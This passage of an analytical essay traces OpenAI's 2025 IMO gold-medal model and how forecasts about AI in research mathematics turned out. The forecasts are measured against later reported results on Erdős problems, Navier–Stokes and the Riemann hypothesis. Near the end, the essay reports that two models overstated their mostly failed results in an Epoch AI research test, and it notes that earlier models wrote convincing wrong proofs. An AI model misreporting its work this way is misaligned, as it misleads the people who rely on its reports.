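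OpenAI's new training wasn't necessary for a gold medal. Models already on sale had most of the ability but lacked a way to catch their own mistakes and enough time to fix them. This is consistent with what OpenAI said about its method. Huang and Yang wrote their instructions specifically for olympiad proofs, whereas OpenAI said it had trained a model that needed no such help. If that is true, OpenAI's approach should be easier to apply to other subjects, because nobody would have to write new instructions for each one. But the score can't show that OpenAI's model needed no such help, since models using a scaffold written for proofs solved the same five problems.

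### "No answer" on Problem 6

OpenAI's team emphasized how the model handled the problem it didn't solve. Hsu said on the podcast that they "threw a lot of compute at problem six", and that the model eventually reported "no answer" instead of making something up. Wei wrote that the model "knew" it had no correct solution, and that this ability had been one of the first signs that the research was working. Brown said this matters because mathematicians had complained that when earlier reasoning models couldn't solve a problem, they wrote a convincing wrong answer, and finding the mistake took careful reading.

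Brown's other example involved a Stanford mathematics professor who had been emailing him the same hard problem since before the release of o1. Brown tried it on each new reasoning model and sent back the output, and each time the professor replied that it was wrong. The IMO model also failed to solve the problem, but it was the first to produce a response saying so.

Public models did not reliably withhold wrong proofs, even when instructed to be honest about incomplete work. On Problem 6, Huang and Yang's scaffold with Gemini produced a supposed proof that no arrangement uses fewer tiles than the obvious one. The proof assumed that every tile is entirely to the left or entirely to the right of the uncovered squares, but a tile can be to the left of the uncovered square in one row and to the right of it in another. IMO markers don't deduct points for a wrong solution and sometimes give a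 point for a partial one, so a system built only to maximise its score would always submit something. The IMO model gave no solution to Problem 6, which is some evidence that OpenAI had trained it to avoid wrong answers.

But two refusals are very few, and Brown claimed only that the model admits ignorance "at least more frequently" than earlier ones. OpenAI didn't publish how often the model confidently submits a wrong proof or how often it gives up on a problem it could have solved, and both figures are needed to judge the ability. Wei also declined to describe the setup, so the refusal on Problem 6 might have come from a separate verifier that rejected every attempt. A refusal produced this way would be just as useful to a mathematician, but the method would work in other subjects only if the verifier could recognise bad answers there too.

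### The promised release

When OpenAI announced the result, it told Edwards that "the techniques will carry forward". Asked whether the breakthrough was in GPT-5, Tworek said it was for a later model, "probably end of year thing". Brown said on the podcast that OpenAI wanted to give mathematicians access but was still working out how.

In late 2025, Tworek announced that a "much better version" of the IMO model would come out in the following months. Marcus asked whether it would replace OpenAI's main GPT-5 series or be a specialized model. As The Decoder reported, Tworek answered that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model. He added that the new model would "obviously not fix all the limitations" of existing language models, "just some".

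OpenAI does not seem to have named any released model as the successor to the IMO model, or said which products use its techniques. Its most advanced mathematics still came from unreleased systems in October 2026, when OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* credited a large set of new results to an "internal frontier model". The techniques may well have reached the public under another name. But OpenAI changes many things between models, so outsiders can't tell which improvements came from Wei's work unless the company says so.

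## From contest problems to research mathematics

The three members of OpenAI's IMO team had different expectations of AI in research. Brown wrote in July 2025 that AI was close to "substantially contributing to scientific discovery". Hsu wrote that it would be no surprise if models were deriving new theorems and contributing to original mathematics by the following year. Wei was more cautious. When the interviewer on the Sequoia Capital podcast asked whether AI would be solving Millennium Prize problems in a year's time, Wei replied, "I think those are still very far away." The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each of these seven problems in 2000, and mathematicians had solved only one by 2025.

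### Wei's scale of thinking time

Wei's caution came from a rough scale of how long very good human solvers take to solve different kinds of problems. The first four figures below are from Wei's announcement of the IMO result, and the last two are from the podcast.

| Kind of problem | Human thinking time |
|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 0.1 minutes |
| MATH (competition problems with short answers) | 1 minute |
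| AIME | 10 minutes |
| IMO | 100 minutes |
| A research result | 1,500 hours |
| A Millennium Prize problem | Tens or hundreds of thousands of hours |

A research result takes about 1,000 times as long as an IMO problem, so the remaining gap was as large as the one between school word problems and the IMO. Wei called this gap "very intimidating", but said that GSM8K, a test of school word problems, had been a standard benchmark only about two years earlier. The length of the problems models could solve had therefore grown tenfold roughly every eight months. At that rate, models would reach research results in mid-2027 and Millennium Prize problems some time in 2028. Wei did not make this projection, and few people at the time would have believed it.

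The scale assumes that if a problem takes people longer, it is harder for a model in about the same proportion. The 2025 contest already had an exception, since no public model that MathArena tested solved the problem students found easiest. The scale also counts all hours alike. Many of the 1,500 hours a mathematician spends on a result go to reading papers and learning techniques from other fields, and a model trained on most of the literature may need very few of those hours. But mathematicians also spend time finding a question worth asking, which contestants never have to do. Brown agreed on the podcast that coming up with interesting problems was still a challenge for models, though he saw no fundamental barrier.

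Brown also said that testing would eventually slow progress, because to test a model that thinks for 1,500 hours, researchers have to wait 1,500 hours for the result.

### What mathematicians expected

Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College, did not accept that a machine able to solve IMO problems would be useful in research. He had an IMO gold medal when he arrived at Cambridge as an undergraduate, but he was in no position to help the research mathematicians there. Unlike IMO problems, which need only school techniques, research needs a deep understanding of modern ideas. Buzzard called it "a big open question" whether AI would get from solving IMO problems to doing research.

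Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, found the gold medal immensely impressive but warned against reading too much into it. Litt had recently solved a problem he had been thinking about since 2017, and another of his papers was 94 pages of dense mathematics for experts. He listed several things that might stop AI from doing such work by itself, including long-term planning, consistency, a lack of training data and unclear rewards. OpenAI claimed progress on the last of these, but the problem is worse in research, where there is no simple way to check whether a half-finished idea is promising. Litt asked whether an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, was clearly on the horizon, and answered, "Obviously not." He added that some or all of the obstacles might be overcome soon, and that most probably would be during his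 career.

Junehyuk Jung, a mathematics professor at Brown University and visiting researcher at Google DeepMind, was more optimistic. He told reporters that AI was less than a year away from helping mathematicians solve open research problems, according to the South China Morning Post.

### The Erdős problems

Three months later, in October 2025, OpenAI vice president Kevin Weil wrote on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on eleven others. For a day or so, this seemed to prove Jung right. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left behind hundreds of open problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom tracks them on a website. Bloom called Weil's claim a dramatic misrepresentation. The website listed a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found existing papers that he had missed. Weil deleted the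 post.

Finding forgotten papers is useful, but it isn't the same as proving theorems. The episode also has little bearing on the IMO model, because GPT-5 did not use that model's new techniques.

OpenAI was more careful when it announced on 20 May that an internal model had disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures (OpenAI, 2026). It also published a companion paper by Bloom and other outside mathematicians who had checked the proof.

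The problem is to place n points on a flat surface so that as many pairs as possible are exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2n. In 1946, Erdős improved on this by rescaling the grid so that one unit is a distance that occurs between a great many pairs of its points. This gives about n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The extra part of the exponent, C/log log n, shrinks very slowly towards zero as n grows. Erdős conjectured that the extra part must shrink towards zero for every arrangement.

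OpenAI's model proved that for infinitely many values of n there are arrangements with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that δ can be 0.014. This is small, but it doesn't shrink as n grows, so the conjecture is false.

The points of a square grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced them with more complicated number systems whose extra symmetries produce more pairs at distance one. It then used known results from algebraic number theory to show that suitable systems exist. Specialists in that field knew these results well but were surprised that they had any connection to points on a plane. Human thinking time probably overstates the difficulty for a model here, because few people know both fields thoroughly,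 while a large language model has read a great deal of both.

Bloom asked in the companion paper whether the proof had taught mathematicians anything new about the problem, and answered with "a moderated yes". OpenAI said the proof marked the first time AI had autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a branch of mathematics. Wei described his earlier excitement about the IMO as "quaint".

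OpenAI described this model much as it had described the IMO model. OpenAI said it was a general-purpose reasoning model and that the company had not trained it specifically for mathematics, built a scaffold to search for proofs or aimed it at this problem. OpenAI had tried it on a collection of Erdős problems, but the announcement gives no success rate for the others.

### Full marks at the 2026 Olympiad

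By the next IMO, in Shanghai in July 2026, the contest was no longer much of a test for the best models. The news agency AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, said their models had scored 42 out of 42. Only seven of the 666 students did so. Xiaohongshu said its model had worked without human help and within a time limit, and that the IMO's organisers had graded its solutions.

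OpenAI does not appear to have entered. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to four other AI models, including one from OpenAI, and reported that all four scored 42. Das arranged his own test and marking, as OpenAI did in 2025, so his results have the same weakness. But with several companies reporting full marks, it hardly matters if one score should have been a point or two lower.

### Two Millennium Prize problems

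The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. One of the Millennium Prize problems is whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds becoming infinite after a finite time. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found the proof in 88 hours. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that OpenAI had formulated its results fully in Lean.

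According to Live Science, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University says OpenAI started using the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, but OpenAI denies having seen that work.

If all 10,000 agents ran the whole time, they worked a total of 880,000 hours, or about a century. This falls within the range that Wei had given for a Millennium Prize problem, although an hour of an agent's work is hardly equivalent to an hour of a mathematician's. Because the agents ran in parallel, OpenAI had its answer in less than four days, which largely avoided the delay that Brown had worried about.

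In October, OpenAI released hundreds more results at once. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) puts the number of significant results at 706. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Quanta Magazine's Konstantin Kakaes counted 377 and wrote that most had come from a single prompt. They may have counted differently, but by either count Hsu's forecast of new theorems had come true many times over.

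The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from Anthropic, not OpenAI. Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, which determines how evenly the prime numbers are spread. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that its AI model Claude had failed to resolve the hypothesis but had found a related new result while trying. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof he had produced with Claude. The same day, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem than OpenAI's.

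Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Alpöge did not publish a prose version because drafts ran to more than 250,000 pages, so computers had to check the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers did this within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code without errors. Two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis as experts had already stated it in Mathlib, Lean's standard mathematics library. Several independent programs then checked the steps, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Andrew Sutherland of MIT also reports that the proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. The checks matched four questions for judging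 such proofs that Buzzard had published eight days earlier.

These checks leave no reasonable doubt that the hypothesis is true, but they don't explain why. Williams points out that mathematicians had worked out in hundreds of papers and books what would follow from the hypothesis, and they can now rely on those consequences. It may take them years to find out whether the proof contains ideas they can use elsewhere.

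### How the predictions turned out

Hsu and Jung were right, and the unit distance proof came about ten months after they spoke. Brown's forecast was about "scientific discovery", which is broader than mathematics, and it had no date, so it would have been hard to prove wrong. But Brown was right about mathematics, because an AI that settles problems specialists have worked on for decades is contributing substantially by any normal standard.

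Wei was wrong about the Millennium Prize problems. OpenAI itself solved one within fourteen months of the 2025 contest, well before even a straight-line extrapolation of Wei's own scale would put it. Oddly, Wei knew the most about the IMO model but made the worst forecast of the three, though he was also the only one whose forecast named a particular set of problems.

Litt's "obviously not" was about what the gold medal showed. The medal alone gave no good reason to expect a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though the remark looks bad sixteen months later. Others with far more evidence still expected a longer wait. According to Williams, Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050, and experienced forecasters gave a 10% chance that AI or anyone else would solve another Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2026.

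Of the obstacles Litt described, unclear rewards turned out to matter less than they seemed for questions that mathematicians have already stated precisely, because Lean can check whether a model has succeeded, however long the proof. If thousands of agents can try every idea, nobody needs to know beforehand which ones are promising.

The answer to Buzzard's open question turned out to be yes. His comparison with an undergraduate left out an important difference, which is that a language model has already read much of the modern mathematics that a student with a gold medal needs years to learn. Still, Buzzard may have been right about the IMO model. OpenAI has not reported any research results from that model, and it failed on the one research-level problem that Brown described giving it.

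### Whether the results support OpenAI's claims about its methods

A correct forecast about AI in general does not show that OpenAI's explanation of its gold medal was correct. All the research results came from later models, and OpenAI does not seem to have said that any of them used the techniques Wei developed for the IMO. The unit distance announcement mentions neither the IMO model nor its methods. In using the word "quaint", Wei compared the two achievements but did not say that one led to the other.

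The unit distance proof is the best evidence for a connection. The model wrote it in prose, and people had to read it to judge it, as with the IMO proofs. If OpenAI's description is accurate, it also shows that a model without special mathematical training can do research. But outsiders know no more about how OpenAI trained this model than about how it trained the IMO model, and OpenAI's main models all learn a great deal of mathematics anyway.

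The Navier–Stokes result looks like a much larger version of the "multi-agent component" that Brown mentioned on the podcast. It also relied on Lean, which OpenAI had made a point of avoiding in 2025. That is consistent with Brown's comment at the time that general AI and formal tools might work better together than either does alone. But the result is weak evidence about hard-to-verify tasks, because a computer could check the finished proof.

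The Riemann proof is even weaker evidence for OpenAI's methods, because another company's model produced it with help from an expert. Torres reports that Kakaes contrasted Alpöge's months of repeated, guided work with the single prompts behind most of OpenAI's October results. At least two companies had found ways to do research mathematics with language models, so whatever was special about OpenAI's technique in July 2025 was probably not essential for such work.

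### Research without a proof to check

Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to resolve the Riemann hypothesis might not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. A model could solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. OpenAI claimed in 2025 that its methods would also help with less tidy work, but the record there is much weaker.

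*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI of whether models can carry out a research project from start to finish. The models had to invent a new AI training method that matched the gain from one human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. The models in the main comparison had never seen the paper describing the human method. They could run experiments costing thousands of dollars, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved only 15% of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 only 2%.

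Both models also overstated their results in their write-ups. The IMO model had reported that it could not solve Problem 6, but over a year later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did not plainly report that it had mostly failed at a research task. Either GPT-5.6 Sol did not use the IMO model's techniques, or the honesty about proofs did not carry over to experiments.

Unclear rewards can't fully explain the low scores, because the models could measure whether a new training method worked. A more likely reason is that testing each idea required an expensive experiment, whereas a model working on a proof can discard a bad idea by reasoning alone. The test also compared the models with only one human method, a published success, which is a demanding standard because many human projects fail.

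Other evidence suggests that the gap may not last. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, written for the evaluation group METR, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the abilities needed for AI research are growing quickly and becoming harder to measure. But in the same month Epoch AI gave six models some of its own staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee. According to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, the six included the two models at the top of Epoch AI's index of general capability, one of them OpenAI's latest.
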